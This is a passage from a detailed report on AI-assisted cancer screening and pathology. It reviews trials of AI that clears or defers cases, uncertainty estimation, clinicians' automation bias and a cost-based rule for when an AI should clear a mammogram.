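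*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested FocalPoint and a rival system on smears from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. The rival also guided cytoscreeners to suspicious areas, but it could not rank slides or clear them. The trial randomly assigned a third of the smears to manual reading only and two thirds to both manual and machine-assisted reading. In the paired group, the worse of the two results determined what happened next, so no woman depended on the machine alone. AITIC later used a similar safeguard in breast screening.

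In the trial, assisted reading found 8% fewer CIN2+ lesions (cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat) than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). With assistance, cytoscreeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day, but the cost per lesion found was almost the same, and the trial report recommended against adopting the technology.

The "no further review" category did much better. It contained 22% of slides but only 3.1% of the CIN2+ lesions detected. Leaving 22% of slides unread at random would have missed about 22% of the lesions. In routine screening samples, the category would have missed less than 1%. If FocalPoint's slides had roughly the trial's average rate of disease, 3.1% is about 11 lesions among 5,100 unread slides, or 2 per 1,000. The true number may be higher, because women whose smears looked normal on both readings usually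 didn't have the examination that would have found a lesion.

In AITIC, letting AI clear exams lost some cancers, but AI help with the remaining exams found many more. In MAVARIC, by contrast, clearing lost little and assisted reading lost more. In most of the missed cases, the machine had directed the cytoscreener to the abnormal cells, but the cytoscreener didn't recognise them as abnormal. The trials may have differed partly because AI marks on a mammogram supplement a full reading, whereas the guided microscope replaced a full reading with a check of a few small areas. Cytoscreeners also found the guided work more monotonous.

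Kitchener and colleagues thought the no-review category deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time. A later deep-learning study, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, added similar evidence. It covered 0.7 million women, and cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results AI had classified as normal. But about 94.5% of the readable routine smears in MAVARIC were normal, so that rate is less impressive than it sounds.

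Changes in screening have also left less for such a machine to do. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* describes the Dutch programme, which first tests women for high-risk types of human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancers. Laboratories examine cells only from women who test positive. The molecular test therefore clears most women, and the remaining smears are more likely to be abnormal.

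### From image tiles to a slide

A tissue slide is harder to score than a smear or a mammogram because one slide can hold healthy tissue, tumour and damaged tissue side by side. A scanned slide is also too large for most networks to process whole, so software cuts it into small tiles and combines the results from hundreds or thousands of them into one. A confidence score for a single tile is of little use to a pathologist who has to report on the patient.

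Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) calculated an uncertainty score for the whole slide in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. Their model distinguished two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. It processed each tile 30 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and they used the spread of the 30 answers as the tile's uncertainty. They discarded tiles above one uncertainty threshold, averaged the uncertainty of the rest, and compared that average with a second threshold for the slide.

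The researchers set both thresholds using only the training data, whereas several earlier studies had chosen theirs after seeing the uncertainty scores of the evaluation cases. On slides from an outside research collection, a model without the uncertainty method was right for 85.3% of patients. With the method, it was right for 97.5% of the patients in its high-confidence group. On 190 slides from the Mayo Clinic, the figures were 94.1% and 100%. Depending on the amount of training data, the high-confidence group included 66% to 100% of patients in the research collection and 71% to 95% at the Mayo Clinic.

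Dolezal and colleagues also ran the model on 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither of the two types, so both possible answers were wrong. The model correctly reported low confidence for 78.5% of them, but it labelled the other 862 with high confidence. The uncertainty score measures how strongly the model's output favours one answer over the other, and the output can strongly favour one even when both are wrong.

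The method also stopped helping when one type of cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data. In the invented screening round, healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 166 to 1. The thresholds might also need a different objective there, because Dolezal and colleagues chose them to maximise Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which gives equal weight to catching wrong answers and keeping right ones.

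### Flagging unreliable prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tried conformal prediction on prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. This method gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. If the set contained both "benign" and "cancer", the system flagged the slide for a pathologist. The researchers calibrated the two diagnoses separately, so software that called every slide benign could not have met the target.

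| | Same laboratory and scanners | Rare types of tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 794 | 179 |
| Errors by the AI alone | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Slides flagged | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Errors on slides not flagged | 1 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0.2% | 8% |

Under familiar conditions, flagging removed 13 of the 14 errors, with about 13 slides flagged for each error removed. The remaining error was a cancer that the system classified as benign.

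The confidence level was 99.9%, but the data probably couldn't support a guarantee that strict. A conformal guarantee at 99.9% needs at least 999 calibration cases of each kind, and the calibration set had only 471 benign slides and 366 with cancer. The result is still good, but it is better read as an observed error rate than as a mathematical guarantee.

The rare tissue consisted of unusual cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer. Olsson and colleagues report an error rate of 2% on these slides, or 3 errors in 179. But the system decided only 36 of them, so its selective risk was 8%. Of the 108 benign slides, it flagged 106 and called the other two cancer. The system was right to send nearly everything unfamiliar to a pathologist, but it was wrong much more often on the few unfamiliar slides it did decide than on the familiar ones.

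The guarantee failed on slides from a new scanner and from two other laboratories. With the new scanner, the error rate exceeded the target at every confidence level, even though the physical slides were the same. A statistical test could detect the change after 49 slides from the new scanner, and after 10 and 12 slides from the two laboratories. A laboratory that ran the test could therefore probably discover the problem within days.

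### Deferring to another stain

A pathologist who is unsure about a slide can order another stain. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), shows the general structure of the tissue. Immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to colour particular kinds of cell, such as the basal cells that surround healthy prostate glands and usually disappear in cancer. A doubtful case can therefore be sent for another test as well as to another person, and much of the research since 2022 is about when the extra test is worth its cost.

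The CONFIDENT trials at the University Medical Center in Utrecht studied this with real patients. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) examined sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that a breast tumour is likely to spread to. Pathologists worked with and without AI in alternating two-week periods, with 100 specimens in the AI group and 90 in the control group. The software outlined suspicious areas in red, orange or yellow. If the pathologist found no tumour on the H&E slides, the laboratory always did the extra stain, so the AI could save a stain only by helping the pathologist find a tumour on those slides.

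Among specimens with metastases, pathologists needed the extra stain to find them in 40% of cases with AI and 44% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were not randomised, and the metastases were smaller in the AI group. After adjustment for size, the relative risk of needing the stain was 0.68 with AI (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). The conclusion that AI reduced staining therefore depends on this adjustment.

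The AI saved about €3,000, or roughly 9% of the expected staining bill. The saving was small because most specimens contain no tumour, and the laboratory stained all of those regardless. About 85% of specimens in the AI group needed the stain, compared with 79% in the control group, because the AI group happened to include more healthy nodes.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose going further by omitting the stain when an AI-assisted pathologist sees no tumour, except in patients who had treatment such as chemotherapy before surgery. They estimate this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 under the trial's rule.

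The accuracy results give some reason for caution. On the H&E slides, pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases (deposits smaller than 2 mm, which usually affect treatment) with AI and 7 of 14 without it. The extra stain revealed the rest. In one of the two cases missed with AI, the software had outlined the tumour, but only in yellow and orange. The slides had an average of seven false yellow outlines each, and the pathologist had probably not checked them all. Both the pathologist and the software missed the other tumour, which lay in tissue burned during surgery.

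Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect for prostate biopsies in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. In their trial of 82 patients, AI reduced the use of extra stains per patient with cancer by 45%. It saved €1,700 but did not significantly reduce reading time. However, the control group's pathologists had the extra stain from the start, while those with AI looked at the H&E slides first and ordered it only when necessary. Some of the saving may have come from that change of routine, which doesn't require AI. Here too, the laboratory stained every slide that looked negative.

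Neither trial shows how many of those negative slides could safely have gone without the stain. Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) studied this using past biopsies from Norway, France and Switzerland in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*. They included only slides for which a pathologist had needed the stain. Of these 510 slides, 250 contained cancer. The AI estimated the probability of cancer from the H&E slide alone. The table adds up the results from the three sites, assuming that the laboratory omits the stain whenever the AI's estimate is below the threshold.

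| Threshold | Stains avoided | Cancers among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 259 | 22 | 8.5% |
| 20% | 241 | 12 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 185 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 1% would require 74 more stains and find 22 more cancers. At the €25 to €50 per stain assumed in the Utrecht trials, each additional cancer found would cost about €85 to €170, so lowering the threshold seems an easy choice.

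The AI's estimates were badly calibrated on these slides. Of the 56 slides between the 1% and 20% thresholds, 12 (21%) contained cancer. A laboratory that trusted the estimates would have expected far fewer. The slides were unusually hard, since pathologists had been unsure about all of them, and a model calibrated on ordinary biopsies could easily be overconfident on such cases.

Finding no missed cancers among 185 slides is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.6%. The share of stains avoided at the 1% threshold ranged from 21% in Switzerland to 44% in Norway, where the model's developers had obtained some of their training slides.

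AI might also order the stain. In *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies*, Chatrian, Colling and colleagues (2021) proposed using AI to request it in advance for doubtful prostate biopsies. This could save the patient some waiting time, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of stains.

In Articulate Pro, a study at three English hospitals, pathologists decided for themselves when to order extra stains. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) compared a period without AI to a later one in which pathologists could see its output throughout. The odds that a case needed extra stains fell by 50%, 57% and 67% at the three sites. The average time to a report fell by 30 hours at one site but did not change significantly at the others.

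In an intermediate phase, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they changed 21 of 386 reports, mostly to revise the cancer's grade, and five of the changes could have affected treatment. In one of the 21 cases, the pathologist had noticed a tiny suspicious area and would normally have considered a stain, but waited to see what the AI flagged. The pathologist therefore did not make the "unassisted" diagnosis quite as they would have without AI.

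### When the diagnosis is the reference standard

A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious mammogram showed cancer, but the reading of the biopsy itself can often be checked only with another stain or by another pathologist. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice*, which describes the design of the Utrecht trials, distinguishes between finding a tumour, which can be checked by staining all the negative cases, and grading one, for which no comparable standard is in routine use.

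Even the check for tumours in the lymph node trial had gaps. The laboratory did not run a confirmatory stain when a pathologist reported a metastasis, so there was no way to count false alarms. The H&E and extra stains together covered only about 10% of each block of tissue.

Blilie and colleagues had two pathologists review the 22 cancers that the AI missed at the 50% threshold. The pathologists thought the evidence in most cases was too weak for a definite diagnosis of cancer, even with the extra stain. So the number of errors counted against the AI depends partly on how much evidence the original pathologist required to diagnose cancer. But three of the 22 were clearly high-grade cancers, in crushed or folded tissue, that a pathologist would be unlikely to overlook.

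Disagreement is even greater for grading. Olsson and colleagues compared their system with 23 specialists who had graded the same 87 biopsies. At a confidence level of 67%, the system's sets of possible grades included 65% of the specialists' individual votes. The sets seem to reflect real disagreement among experts, and more training data would not necessarily make them smaller.

Learning to defer doesn't work when the recorded truth is the pathologist's own report, because the pathologist is then right by definition in every training case and Mozannar and Sontag's rule defers every case. To learn anything useful, the system needs a standard that can contradict the pathologist, such as a stain, a panel of other pathologists or the patient's later history.

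AI can also influence the standard it is measured against. Articulate Pro measured the AI's accuracy against the final report, which pathologists signed after seeing the AI's output. This probably made the AI look somewhat more accurate than it was. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the study as evidence of safety. That is reasonable for software whose output a pathologist always checks, but the study could not detect cancers that both the AI and the pathologist had missed.

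### Signing out normal biopsies

No prospective trial seems to have let AI sign out normal biopsies without a pathologist reading them. *Paradigm shifts in prostate biopsy strategies in the era of precision medicine*, a 2026 review, mentions modelling studies in which AI reduced the number of biopsy cores needing a pathologist by up to 80%, but notes that these estimates are mainly retrospective or hypothetical. The closest pathology has come to this in a large trial is therefore FocalPoint, which classed some smears as not needing to be read, although people still read every slide as a precaution.

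Retrospective results can look good enough to justify a trial. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, found that their AI missed none of 109 prostate slides with cancer, while the majority verdict of 11 pathologists missed two. With only 109 slides, the true miss rate could be nearly 3%. The two specialists who set the reference diagnoses also worked without extra stains. The developers intend the AI's output as a prompt for review.

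Results were less favourable in Articulate Pro. In the phase where pathologists recorded a diagnosis first, 17% to 23% of the patients whom the AI alone would have called benign had an abnormal final report. Of these 11 patients, nine had a small area that was suspicious but not definite enough to call cancer, and two had cancer. In the later phase the figure was between 0% and 13%, and none of the six patients with abnormal reports had definite cancer. Patients with a suspicious area still need monitoring, and pathologists disagree about how to recognise such areas. Pathologists in the study nevertheless ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function.

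The potential gain is also smaller than in screening. Before the study, 55% to 76% of prostate biopsy cases at the three hospitals were malignant, so even perfect software could have cleared no more than 45% of patients.

The number of slides per patient reduces this further. In Olsson and colleagues' main test, the system flagged 28% of benign slides. If a healthy man has 12 slides and each independently has a 28% chance of being flagged, the chance that none is flagged is 0.72¹², or about 2%. The real figure would be higher, because flags probably cluster in the same men. Still, a system that clears most benign slides could leave the pathologist with slides to read from almost every patient. The pathologist would save time by reading three or four of a man's slides instead of 12, but would still have to sign his report.

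## What do clinicians do with the AI's advice, and with its silence?

An AI can mislead a clinician in two ways. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, such as recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software raised no alarm. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) draws this distinction for psychologists, and it applies equally to reading scans. An AI that defers withholds doubtful advice, which should reduce errors of commission, but clinicians may read something into its silence.

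### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the AI as simulated, with wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

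Radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The fall from 80% probably overstates the harm. The experiment did not include readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, and correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone. The error rate of 30% is also far higher than a clinic would accept. Strikingly, readers kept following advice that was wrong so often, but they might behave differently with software that is wrong once in a hundred cases, because they would have less reason to doubt it and less practice at catching its errors. In a study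 from Milan, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists given deliberately wrong advice changed their decisions to follow it in about a third of cases.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested commercial software that looks for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software's marks, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. Without the marks, the three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spots were harmless in 19 of 30 readings. With the marks, they were certain in 7 and recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way.

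The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues had told all the readers to look at the software's marks before the original images, which may have strengthened the effect. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, so teaching them to trust the software less would not prevent that kind of unnecessary follow-up.

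AI advice also both helped and harmed pathologists' readings in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025). Eight French pathologists graded 115 biopsy slides from the larynx with and without AI. They recognised 88.8% of invasive cancers with AI and 82.7% without it, or about 35 misses instead of 54 across 312 readings of cancer slides. However, in five readings, a pathologist who recognised the cancer without AI missed it when shown the AI's wrong answer.

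Less experienced pathologists followed those wrong answers even though the screen had labelled all of them low-confidence. Such a label is a mild form of deferral, because it warns the reader about an answer but still shows it. On low-confidence slides, the pathologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis was almost the same with AI as without it (0.53 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Hiding the low-confidence answers would therefore have lowered average agreement very little, provided the pathologists then read those slides as they would without AI.

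Language models give advice as text, often with reasons, and physicians can follow that advice into error too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

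The trial took place in Pakistan, and its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, emphasises that physicians were free to ignore the chatbot. Because both groups had ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether a chatbot that is sometimes wrong is worse than none. It also had no group without the course, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

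Clinicians also ignore good advice. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied errors of omission in screening using a set of 60 mammograms that included 14 cancers the AI had missed. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the set without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. With the AI, their median sensitivity for the cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also settled on points in those images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47).

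The results for false marks are harder to explain. On 14 healthy exams where the AI had raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. It should have fallen if they had simply followed the marks. Low scores may have reassured readers about worrying spots, since each mark came with a score out of 100 and the system showed marks with scores as low as 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's exam with marks scored at 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and only two did with it.

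The readers may also have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, when all of them used AI. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI did. A 32-point drop seems too large for this to be the whole explanation, but the study would have been stronger if half of the readers had started with AI.

The test set also contained far more AI errors than a radiologist would see in practice. In a different eye-tracking study, which RSNA describes, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and were more accurate overall with AI support. The invented screening round allows a rough comparison of the cancers lost and gained. If the AI left 6 of the 59 deferred cancers unmarked, then at the rates Taib and colleagues found, a radiologist would find about four of the six without AI and two with it. To make up for this, the AI's marks on the other 53 would have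 to help the radiologist find two cancers they would otherwise miss. The gains in MASAI and AITIC suggest that they would.

### "The model defers to you"

A clinician who sees an unmarked mammogram may reasonably assume that the AI found nothing. An explicit deferral ought to prevent that assumption by making clear that the AI is not giving an answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians interpret deferrals this way.

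Their cases came from the records of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or a combination. An AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning that it was likely. Of the resulting 135 predictions, the researchers set aside 28 that were nearly all wrong.

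Each of the 259 clinicians treated nine of these patients in an online survey. They had no AI help with the first three. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every prediction. Whenever the remaining 134 would have seen one of the 28 bad predictions, they instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. To continue, they had to tick a statement that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

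The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. This made the deferral rule much better than any real one, since only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right, so a poor deferral rule can't explain the errors that remained. The table covers only decisions about the 28 bad predictions.

| | Without AI | Bad predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
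| Condition present but untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Condition absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce undertreatment. When a patient had one of these conditions, the bad prediction was nearly always "unlikely". Clinicians left the condition untreated 41% of the time when they saw that prediction and 42% of the time when they saw the deferral message instead.

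Overall accuracy with deferral looks better for diagnosis than for treatment. Treatment accuracy was 55% with deferral and 62% without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had registered in advance as their main outcome, recovered almost completely, but clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

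The comparison with unaided clinicians is weaker because everyone treated the patients without AI first, and by the end of the survey they might have been treating fewer conditions for some other reason. Only the comparison between the two AI groups is randomised, and it shows that deferral reduced unnecessary treatment and left undertreatment unchanged.

Deferral still did best across all the predictions. On the 107 that were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% in the deferral group. Combining these figures with those for the 28 bad predictions, weighted by number, gives overall accuracy of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. A hospital that wanted only to minimize wrong decisions would choose deferral, at least if its system could pick out bad predictions this well.

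### Why a deferral might lead to undertreatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the AI found no sign of the condition, even though they ticked a box stating that it does not mean this. Or the predictions that remain on the screen may draw attention away from the missing one. For example, a patient may have both heart failure and pneumonia. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, the clinician already has an explanation for the breathlessness, and could easily prescribe a diuretic for the heart failure and forget the antibiotic.

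An experiment could separate these explanations by having the AI defer on all three conditions at once for some patients. If clinicians still undertreated those patients without seeing any other prediction, distraction could not be the cause.

The effect was weaker among the 78 clinicians who said they had used a decision support tool in practice. When the AI deferred, their rate of undertreatment was 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points for the 181 who had not used one. Clinicians might learn from experience what a missing prediction means. But the study was too small to test differences between subgroups, and most of the experienced users had used such tools for fewer than half of their patients.

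The experienced group was also older and included more physicians and fewer physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Age might explain the result, but the difference in roles probably doesn't, because undertreatment rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among the others (10 points).

The survey took about 20 minutes and participants received a $50 gift card, whereas a hospital doctor has more at stake but also more distractions. The doctor can usually examine the patient again, order another test or change the treatment the next morning, any of which might correct an early omission. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the 45 patients all came from one hospital and the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for treatment accuracy without AI runs from 47% to 75%.

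### An experiment in which deferral helped

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), had a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. They used 80 photographs on which an AI had deferred, selected so that its best guess was right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message.

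| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | About 56% correct |
| Message says the AI deferred | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

(The approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder.

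Showing the guess did more harm than good because photographs that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too. When the AI was right, most people would have agreed with it anyway, so seeing its guess without a deferral message raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When the AI was wrong, people were often unsure and more easily swayed, so seeing its guess lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

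This task had only one yes-or-no question, so when the AI deferred, nothing else on the screen could distract participants. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, predictions for other conditions stayed visible. This difference is consistent with the idea that visible predictions distract from the missing one, but doesn't prove it, because the studies differ in many other ways. Bondi and colleagues' participants were not clinicians, although two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew the AI had deferred. The main results are overall accuracies, which could hide a shift towards missed animals.

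Deferring a whole mammogram is more like the photograph task than the hospital survey. The radiologist has one main question, and the higher share of cancers among deferred exams may encourage a closer look, as it may have done in AITIC. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe points out that clearing half of all screening exams would double the prevalence in the rest, and that readers miss more when prevalence is low. Deferral in screening could therefore help or harm radiologists' performance, and any benefit would need to be measured before anyone relied on it.

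### What a simulation leaves out

Simulations such as Leibig and colleagues' and CoDoC's insert a clinician's earlier opinion wherever the AI defers, so they leave out any effect the deferral has on the clinician. If clinicians react to a deferral as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' survey, these simulations will be too optimistic. Dvijotham, who led the work on CoDoC, had also co-written the Serengeti study, so the problem was known before CoDoC appeared.

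The possible error is large compared with the number of cancers that clearing exams would miss. In the survey, undertreatment was about a third higher with deferral than without AI. If misses in screening rose in the same proportion, a radiologist in the invented round would miss 10 or 11 of the 59 deferred cancers instead of about 8. Those two or three extra misses would outnumber the single cancer among the 6,000 cleared exams. No simulation based on old readings would reveal them. The survey's figure may not apply to mammograms, and radiologists could even miss fewer cancers with deferral.

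A clinician's unaided accuracy may also decline after years of working with AI. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies, which doctors use to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the doctors' caseload may have changed too. But if the decline is real, a deferral rule based on clinicians' accuracy before the AI arrived will send cases to clinicians who are now less accurate than the rule assumes.

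A reader study can test the assumption fairly cheaply before a system goes live. Clinicians would read similar cases with the actual deferral screen and with no AI, in random order. The researchers would need to report missed disease and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same when one rises and the other falls.

### Changing the message

Since clinicians react to how a system defers, better wording might help. Bondi and colleagues' results suggest telling people about the deferral and hiding the AI's guess. Jabbour and colleagues did both and added a compulsory explanation, but undertreatment remained high. They did not compare wordings. A message such as "pneumonia not assessed" might work better than one about the model deferring, since it names the question the clinician still has to answer.

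Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* that systems could show the probability of each output. The larynx study suggests this alone may not help much, because its screen showed a percentage and a high or low confidence label, and less experienced pathologists still followed wrong answers marked low-confidence. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence answers but have not yet tested it.

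Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to set thresholds for marking mammograms so that fewer cancers go unmarked, since readers can dismiss false marks. Their own readers, who were very experienced, did dismiss them, but the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study often did not. Exams with more marks also take longer to read. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for exams without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

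### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another proposal is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded a first judgement. Sánchez includes this in a framework for good reliance on AI, but does not present the framework as a tested method.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this order with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant judged three arm or hand examinations from a set of 21, then saw a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis. The AI was right on 12 of the 21. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether judging first reduced the harm from wrong advice.

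The order is also difficult to enforce. In Articulate Pro, a pathologist who was supposed to record an independent diagnosis waited to see what the AI would flag before judging a suspicious area. MASAI's radiologists looked at the images before displaying the AI's marks, as instructed. The trial's results were good, but it did not test that instruction separately.

There is still a case for having clinicians record their own judgement first when the AI defers on only some conditions. If they had to commit to a judgement on pneumonia before seeing the AI's score for heart failure, the score could not distract them from that first judgement. Learning to defer also requires a continuing record of what clinicians think without the AI's advice, and these judgements would provide it. However, recording them would take extra time, which would reduce any time the AI saves.

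### Learning from experience

Training clinicians in advance did not remove the problem. Physicians followed ChatGPT's errors after 20 hours of training, and the French pathologists had received a video tutorial and a written guide. None of these studies compared trained with untrained clinicians, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Practice with feedback looks more promising. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots in two or more colours and saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% among people with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% among those with an underconfident one.

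Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a simple formula. Let c be the AI's stated confidence and v the chance a person gives it of being right. Then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

where b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how much weight the person gives to its confidence. With the overconfident AI, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. At first, then, people treated a stated confidence of 60% as about a 70% chance of being right. After 50 rounds, they treated it as about 32%. A stated 80% went from about 80% to 88%.

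This is much like Platt scaling, which fits a curve to a model's scores, except that people do it in their heads. Like Platt scaling, it can't improve how the scores rank the answers. The scores in the experiment were so informative that an ideal observer could have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. The medical models' scores in earlier tests were far less informative.

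People had more trouble when the AI was more likely to be right at low confidence than at high confidence. Accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Gemma-4-12B showed this reversed pattern on brain scans of healthy volunteers, but on patients' scans it was more likely to be right when its confidence was high. A clinician who had learned to read the score on one group would therefore have misread it on the other.

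It would also be hard to get 50 rounds of prompt feedback in a screening programme. In the invented screening round, a radiologist would have to read about 3,400 deferred exams to come across 50 cancers, and might not learn about the missed ones for years. A programme could provide the practice sooner by using old exams with known outcomes, including some with cancers that the AI left unmarked.

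## How should the threshold depend on the stakes and on the model's errors about itself?

Deferring an exam to a radiologist helps a woman with cancer only if the radiologist finds the cancer. Deferring a healthy woman's exam takes up the radiologist's time and may lead to a false recall. Once a programme puts a value on each of these outcomes, it can calculate the risk of cancer below which the AI should clear an exam.

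### The clearing rule

Let p be the risk that the woman has cancer and H the harm of missing it. Let s be the radiologist's chance of catching a cancer on this kind of exam, f the chance of recalling a healthy woman, and R the harm of a false recall. Finally, let k be the price of a read, meaning the value of the time and attention it takes. Then

expected cost of clearing = pH

expected cost of deferring = k + p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fR

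The AI should clear the exam if the first cost is lower, which happens when

p < (k + fR) / (sH + fR)

The top of the fraction is the cost of reading a healthy woman's exam. The bottom is almost entirely sH, the expected benefit of reading the exam of a woman with cancer. Chow's rule instead has a single fixed penalty for deferring.

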